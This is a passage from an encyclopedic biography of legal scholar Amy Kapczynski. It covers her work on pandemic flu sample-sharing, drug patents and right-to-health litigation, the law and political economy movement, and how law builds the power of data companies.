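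Kapczynski's answer to how governments know what to fund is what she calls open science, in which researchers share their findings, other scientists judge the work, and governments use those judgements to allocate money. But she concedes that the system responds more to countries with money and accountable governments. Some African laboratories in the network lack funds, so public funding can reproduce part of the bias towards the rich that she criticises in prices.

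Sharing also broke down after H5N1 returned in 2005. Some scientists complained that others had used their samples without giving credit, and a few patents held by network laboratories deepened the distrust. Indonesia stopped sending samples, and the network nearly collapsed. Governments settled the dispute in 2011 with an agreement that required vaccine companies to contribute money for pandemic preparedness. Kapczynski concludes that a large group can share valuable work without intellectual property, but that under strain it needs organisations and contracts as well as goodwill.

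That conclusion put her at odds with some of her allies. Benkler had described commons-based production as making "rare use of formal processes; never of law or managerial fiat". In *Intellectual Property's Leviathan* (2015), Kapczynski criticises the view that the state is clumsy and easily corrupted, which she thinks both defenders and critics of intellectual property have absorbed from neoliberalism. She uses that term for a way of governing that protects markets from democratic demands. Critics who accept this view of the state therefore put their hopes in volunteers and overlook public institutions. In a 2015 post on Balkinization, she offered the flu network as a counterexample, because states are essential to it but no central authority runs it.

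The network is good evidence that scientists can sustain expensive, useful research without patents, but weaker evidence about new drugs. It mostly produces virus samples, data and seed strains, much of which patent law does not protect. Private companies usually make the vaccines and hold many patents on flu vaccines and treatments, although public money supports much of that research. Governments also gain directly from tracking a virus that may reach their own citizens. The flu laboratories do not have to pay for large clinical trials and accept the risk of failure, as the developer of a drug for a chronic disease would.

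### India's patent law and the right to health

TRIPS obliges most countries to grant drug patents. Kapczynski (2009), in *Harmonization and Its Discontents*, examined how much choice this left them. India began granting patents on medicines themselves in 2005, but its parliament added safeguards for access. One of them denies a patent on a new form of a known drug unless the new form works better. Some of the safeguards were "entirely novel", according to the abstract reprinted by International Law Reporter (2010). Kapczynski argued that the formal terms of TRIPS left developing countries room for such measures.

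Countries that use that room can face retaliation. When Thailand overrode several drug patents, the United States withdrew some trade preferences and companies withdrew medicines from the country. Kapczynski gives this example in *The Right to Medicines in an Age of Neoliberalism*, an essay about another route to medicines, in which patients sue their governments for treatment.

In Brazil, at least 40,000 people a year sue the government for medicines or other health services, and 80 to 90 per cent of them win. Colombians brought an estimated 1.3 million right-to-health cases between 1999 and 2014. These rulings make the government pay when a patient cannot, which seems to remedy the unfairness of prices, but in 2008 just seven court-ordered drugs took about 22 per cent of Colombia's public medicines budget.

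Kapczynski argues that right-to-health lawsuits can worsen inequality. Courts order governments to provide a drug regardless of its price, which for a new drug depends mainly on its patent. The government must then pay whatever the company can charge, which leaves less for patients who have not sued. Judges usually treat this price as a product of the market, although the state grants the patent and courts enforce it. She concludes that if the right to health can compel a government to buy a drug, it should also affect whether a company can enforce its monopoly.

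Activists tried this argument with the HIV drug Kaletra, which took up about a third of the medicines budget of Brazil's AIDS programme. They asked a Brazilian court to order a compulsory licence, so that the government could use generics. The court rejected the claim at a preliminary stage, partly because the United States might retaliate. A Colombian court also refused a licence in 2012 but, as Infojustice reports, required the government to control Kaletra's price. The price fell by about half, though it remained roughly twice that of a generic.

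Courts in India and Kenya went further. In *Roche v. Cipla*, an Indian court cited the constitutional right to life when it refused to stop sales of a generic cancer drug while the patent dispute continued. This interim decision did not establish that patients' rights outweigh a valid patent. Kenya's High Court struck down a law against counterfeit medicines because its wording also covered legitimate generics.

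Cheaper drugs would not answer every criticism of these lawsuits. Octavio Ferraz, who studies the Brazilian cases, argues that they mostly benefit people who can get to court, and those people are unlikely to be the poorest. Generics would save the government money but would not change who sues. Overriding a patent also doesn't help if no other company can make the drug, which is a particular risk with rare diseases. In another Indian case, a court ordered the government to supply a child with a treatment for one such disease that cost $10,000 a month.

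Other scholars defend the litigation because it has pushed governments, especially Colombia's, to improve their health systems. The human rights lawyer Lisa Forman responded to the essay in *Is the Right to Medicines a Canary in the Human Rights Coalmine?*, writing that Kapczynski "presciently points out the weaknesses" of relying on courts for medicines. Kapczynski does not expect judges to bring about most of the change. She finds it hard to imagine a lawsuit that would make a government create a serious research programme for the diseases of the poor, and thinks campaigners will have to win that through politics.

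## Law and political economy, data and private power

By 2015 Kapczynski was arguing that both sides of the patent debate had absorbed neoliberal ideas about markets and the state. Law and political economy (LPE) extends that criticism to legal thought as a whole. It also led her to re-examine her earlier work, because she came to think that campaigners for open knowledge, including her, had unintentionally helped companies such as Google.

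### From a seminar to the LPE Project

The movement began with a meeting in Kapczynski's office on 18 November 2016, ten days after Donald Trump was elected president. According to The New Journal's *Left-Wing at Yale Law* (2021), five law students came, frustrated that their courses separated economic questions about who gets what from political questions about who holds power. Kapczynski asked how she could help, and they decided they wanted a new course. One of the students, Nick Werle, suggested the theme "political economy", an old name for the study of how politics and the economy shape each other.

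Seventeen students took the seminar in spring 2017. They started with Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian political economist who argued that markets always depend on law and other institutions, and went on to subjects ranging from trade to prisons. Lina Khan, who led the session on antitrust (the law against monopolies), became chair of the Federal Trade Commission four years later. The LPE Project's *Origins of the Blog* says the group started the LPE Blog to take the discussion beyond Yale.

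Kapczynski invited David Singh Grewal and Jedediah Purdy (now Britton-Purdy), two law professors who had spoken to the class, to found the blog with her. The New Journal dates its launch to October 2017, but the founders' manifesto is dated 6 November. A week later, Farrell (2017), in *Law and Political Economy blog*, welcomed "a new intellectual movement".

According to the LPE Project's *Our Team*, the three professors founded the Project in 2018 with K. Sabeel Rahman, a legal scholar who also led the think tank Demos. It got fully under way in spring 2019, when the Hewlett Foundation gave it $610,000 and it could hire an executive director. In *Announcing the New Law and Political Economy Project*, the Project promised conferences, working groups, teaching materials, and links to activists and policy specialists. The announcement calls Kapczynski both a "co-director" and a "faculty director",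 so the two titles may mean the same job.

Her seminar eventually drew nearly 100 students, just under a sixth of the law school, and by 2021 more than a dozen law schools had LPE student groups. Two earlier networks of scholars, ClassCrits and APPEAL, had similar aims. The New Journal suggests that LPE differed because law students were asking for it. Kapczynski gave them a course, colleagues and a way to get funding, and they did most of the unpaid work on the blog.

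Yale employs the Project's staff, which limits the founders' control. In March 2025 the university dismissed the deputy director, Helyeh Doutaghi, an Iranian scholar and outspoken critic of Israel. *Yale fires legal scholar amid review of possible ties to 'sham charity'* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by Connecticut Public, gives both accounts. Yale said she had refused for several weeks to answer questions in person about "serious allegations". These included a possible link to Samidoun, a pro-Palestinian network that the United States had designated a "sham charity" for a terrorist organisation in October 2024. Yale pointed to a page on Samidoun's website that identified her as a member.

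Doutaghi denied being uncooperative and said she had offered to answer in writing, partly because she feared detention and deportation. She said the web page dated from 2022, before the designation, and that Yale had fired her for criticising the war in Gaza. When the reporter asked whether she belonged to Samidoun, she said only that she was not involved in any group that violates US law.

Kapczynski wrote in *Statement from the Faculty Director of the LPE Project* that the dismissal "was not my decision, and I opposed it". She and eleven other scholars then published *A Call To Defend Free Speech From Weaponized Allegations of Terrorism Ties*. They called Yale's reaction "fear-based and excessive" and pointed out that the university had made no finding of wrongdoing.

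### The twentieth-century synthesis

The four founders' main argument, set out in *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework* (2020), is that legal scholars have divided their subject in two since the 1970s. Scholars treat contracts, property, antitrust and intellectual property as being about the economy, and judge their rules by efficiency. They treat constitutional law as being about politics, and discuss liberty and equality there but largely leave out economic power. The founders call this division the "Twentieth-Century Synthesis". Under it, hardly anyone asks how law helped to create an unequal distribution of wealth, or how the wealthy turn money into political influence.

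Efficiency here usually means "wealth maximisation", under which a thing should go to whoever would pay most for it. Suppose a city can build a park in a rich neighbourhood, whose residents would pay $3 million for it, or in a poor one, whose residents would pay $1 million. By this test, the park should go to the rich neighbourhood even if the poor one has no other green space, because what people will pay depends on how much they have.

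Defenders reply that the government can compensate the poor through taxes and benefits. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two leading scholars of law and economics, made the most sophisticated version of this argument. They argue that taxing the rich already discourages some work, and that redistributing through other legal rules is worse because it discourages work in the same way and also makes those rules less efficient. Britton-Purdy and colleagues answer that such compensation is hard to achieve in practice. They acknowledge that few scholars still defend wealth maximisation as a moral theory, but say that people return to it because money is easiest to measure.

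Will Bloom, who took the first seminar, told The New Journal that he encountered this reasoning on his first day of law school. His contracts class was discussing a farmer who had sold his farm while drunk. The professor said the farmer could have bought the land back if he valued it more than the buyer did. Bloom asked what would happen if the farmer could not afford it. As he remembers it, the professor said they did not think about that "because then the theory won't work".

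Antitrust law is an example of this change. Lawmakers had once worried that large companies would dominate politics as well as markets. Scholars and courts narrowed this concern to whether consumers were worse off, and often considered only whether prices had risen. As a result, the founders say, antitrust law now permits large mergers but restrains independent workers, such as Uber drivers, from acting together.

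In constitutional law, the founders blame an increasingly conservative Supreme Court more than they blame economists. In 1973 the Court refused to give poor people special protection as a group, which allowed school funding to vary with local wealth. It also expanded freedom of speech to cover campaign spending and the sale of doctors' prescription records. The Court declined to interfere in the first case and struck down laws in the others, but the founders argue that all of these decisions gave private economic power more protection.

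In place of the synthesis, they want scholars to study power rather than efficiency and to pursue equality rather than neutrality. They also call for "a candid and risky embrace of democracy", which means letting voters and legislatures make more of the decisions that economists and judges now treat as technical. A lawyer who took this approach to a merger would ask what the new company could do to its workers, its suppliers and the political process, even if its prices fell.

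### Objections from outside and inside

*Law and Political Economy*, an article defending law and economics, argues that LPE has no coherent theory and does not engage with empirical evidence. The second charge is too broad, since the founders cite studies of wages, industrial concentration and political influence. But their history of legal thought rests mainly on well-known cases and scholarship, and they warn readers that "to everything we say there will be counterexamples". They do not measure how often efficiency arguments changed what courts decided. A 2015 survey cited in The New Journal found that nearly 80 per cent of Yale law students preferred efficiency to equality, compared with less than half of Americans. This fits the founders' account, but the students may have held those views before they arrived.

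Another critique, *The Law and Political Economy Project*, describes LPE as an ideological movement with substantial foundation funding. Law and economics had far more such funding, including $68 million from the Olin Foundation, set up by a chemicals and munitions magnate, which spent nearly $20 million of it at Yale.

The charge that LPE lacks a theory is harder to answer, and Purdy, one of its founders, has expressed a similar worry. He told The New Journal that "critical work is just not nearly enough" and that the movement needed ideas on which people could build institutions. Law and economics gave first-year students a simple method they could apply to almost any subject. Power, equality and democracy are harder to measure, and they can conflict, as when a majority votes for a policy that increases inequality. The founders' proposals help lawyers see what to look for but are much less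 useful for deciding a case.

### How law builds the power of data companies

Kapczynski applied the approach to technology companies in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), a review of two books. The first, Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, describes how Google used search data to improve its results, then in 2002 began using it to predict which advertisements people would click. Better predictions brought in more money, so Google and its competitors looked for more data, first from browsers and phones and later from televisions and other household devices. Zuboff fears that companies can now steer people's behaviour as well as predict it.

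Kapczynski accepts this account of the business model and agrees that it threatens personal autonomy. She is less convinced that companies can control behaviour. In the most significant study to find that personality-targeted advertising worked, the ads led to about one extra purchase for every 7,700 people targeted. But she says it would be foolish to dismiss the danger, because there are few studies and the techniques will improve.

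Kapczynski mainly objects that Zuboff worries about individual autonomy and says little about monopoly, wages or inequality. A disabled person whose support an automated system cuts off, or a defendant whose bail depends on a flawed algorithm, has much more to lose than other people. Zuboff admires Apple, which collects less data than Google. Kapczynski does not find a world of companies like Apple appealing, since a company can respect its customers' privacy and still avoid taxes or treat its workers badly.

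She also rejects Zuboff's claim that these companies thrive on "lawlessness". On this point she prefers the second book, *Between Truth and Power* by the legal scholar Julie Cohen, though she calls it extremely dense. Cohen writes about informational capitalism, an economy in which profit and power depend heavily on control of data and information. The term covers Amazon's power over its sellers and Uber's power over its drivers, as well as Google's advertising. Cohen traces how changes in law made this power possible, and Kapczynski adds several more.

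Although legal scholars often say that nobody owns data, several legal rules together give companies much of what ownership would. Kapczynski argues that letting anyone collect data and keep it is itself a legal rule, which favours companies in a position to collect the most. Other rules add to the advantage. Courts enforce online terms that users accept with a click and cannot negotiate. The Federal Trade Commission generally allowed companies to gather data if they had given notice and obtained consent, even if the notice was unreadable. Trade secret law helps companies keep the data and their methods of analysis from others.

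She finds an early version of this arrangement in a 1990 California case. Doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed cells from John Moore, a leukaemia patient, and used them to develop a patented cell line without telling him. The state's highest court held that he did not own the cells, because his claim might discourage medical research. The patent still protected the cell line others had made from them. A dissenting judge noted that the court could have shielded innocent researchers without rejecting Moore's claim.

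The review also contains Kapczynski's sharpest criticism of the access to knowledge movement. Its supporters had opposed property rights in data and celebrated free sharing online. Google benefited from both, and its Android phones run on open-source software that volunteers helped to write. "Though we did not wish it", she writes, "our ideas have helped consolidate" private power, or at least have not adequately contested it. She shows that activists and companies often wanted the same rules, but leaves other scholars to determine how much the activists' arguments influenced the outcome.

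This history helps explain why she puts democracy beside privacy. Privacy law usually relies on individual consent, but people cannot meaningfully consent when they do not know what data a company collects or how it will use them. One person's refusal also does nothing about a monopoly or a biased algorithm. Only a government can deal with those, so Kapczynski worries most about laws that stop governments from acting. She calls this "encasement", a term she takes from the historian Quinn Slobodian, and her three examples are trade secrets, free speech and trade agreements. Canada, for instance, had required companies to store some sensitive data, such as health records, on local servers so that Canadian law would be easier to apply, but the revised North American trade agreement forbids such rules.

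### Secrecy, free speech and public oversight

Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to tell state regulators what was in their cigarettes. Regulators could publish the ingredients if they found that doing so could benefit public health. The companies objected that their recipes were trade secrets.

They relied on the Fifth Amendment, which says the government must pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court had held that a trade secret can be such property, and that the government must pay if it releases company data it had expressly promised to keep secret. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and struck down the Massachusetts law. It held that the companies had invested in the expectation of secrecy and that the law's health benefits did not outweigh that expectation. Among its reasons was the lack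 of evidence that the secret ingredients were harmful.

The ruling put the state in a difficult position, since independent researchers cannot easily test an undisclosed ingredient. Massachusetts could in principle have paid for the right to publish, but the recipe of a leading brand might be worth a fortune. Kapczynski calls trade secrecy under this theory "a profound impediment to democracy". Companies have made similar arguments against disclosing fracking chemicals, the workings of voting machines and the prices of medicines. She expects technology companies to make them about their data and algorithms.

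Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping a recipe from competitors, but that is a better argument against publishing it than against disclosing it to regulators in confidence. The Massachusetts law combined disclosure to regulators with publication. Kapczynski's LPE Project biography lists trade secrecy and data among her research in progress, and she published an article on the history of trade secrets in 2022.

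Companies also use the First Amendment's protection of speech to resist regulation. When a website sued Google in 2002 for maliciously lowering its search ranking, the court treated the ranking as Google's opinion and ruled for Google. Other courts have held that software is speech. Kapczynski replies that the First Amendment exists so that people can take part in governing themselves, and that the program controlling a car's brakes has nothing to do with this. She concedes that search rankings are a closer case. Courts also had a good reason to protect software initially, since one early ruling protected an academic whom the government had stopped from sharing encryption code.

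She had made the same argument about medicines in *The Lochnerized First Amendment and the FDA* (2018). The title refers to *Lochner v. New York*, a 1905 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Kapczynski thinks judges now use freedom of speech in much the same way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses after the company has produced evidence that it works. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not make it a crime simply to promote an approved drug for other uses.

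The case for that ruling is that doctors may already prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, so accurate information about those uses is valuable. But a company that can advertise a use without testing it has less reason to pay for a trial. Kapczynski argues that the FDA's rules have helped the drug market as well as patients, because they produce information that an unregulated market would not.

### Data, democracy and AI

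In October 2020, the LPE Project and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University held a conference on how data affects self-government. In her introduction to the resulting essays, published by the Knight Institute as *Data and Democracy*, Kapczynski warns that releasing data can also harm democracy, which complicates her case against secrecy.

The example comes from an essay by Bertrall Ross and Douglas Spencer on American elections. Laws that Congress passed in the 1990s to make voter registration easier and prevent fraud also gave political parties detailed data about voters. Ross and Spencer found that where parties had more of this data, they put less effort into mobilising poor voters, perhaps because poor people vote less often and contacting them seems less worthwhile. If the parties ignore them, they become even less likely to vote. The finding is a correlation, so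 other differences between places could explain part of it.

Kapczynski concludes that simply opening data to everyone tends to help those who already have the money and expertise to use it. She prefers what she calls "publicity", meaning access that serves a public purpose and often comes with conditions. Her position differs greatly from the early optimism about open access, but she still wants citizens and experts to see much more of the information that companies and governments hold.

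In the introduction, she also writes that machine-learning systems are not "in any real sense of the word, 'intelligent'", because they depend on their data and on choices people make. One system for assessing COVID-19 patients predicted worse outcomes when a scan used the same font as hospitals with sicker patients. She thought people overestimated what such systems could do, and that outsiders could not readily explain or check the systems' outputs. In her 2020 review, she had similarly pointed to the failure of Google's flu tracker and the disappointing results of IBM's Watson in cancer care.

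Those examples predate ChatGPT, and AI has become far more capable since, so her doubts about its abilities are far less convincing now. Her concern about secrecy holds up better, because a powerful system that outsiders cannot examine is at least as hard to hold to account as a weak one. In the 2025 letter about Doutaghi's dismissal, Ahmed and colleagues, including Kapczynski, say that an "AI-powered" online publication with no identifiable reporters first made the accusations against Doutaghi, and warn universities that people are using AI and bots to harass protesters.
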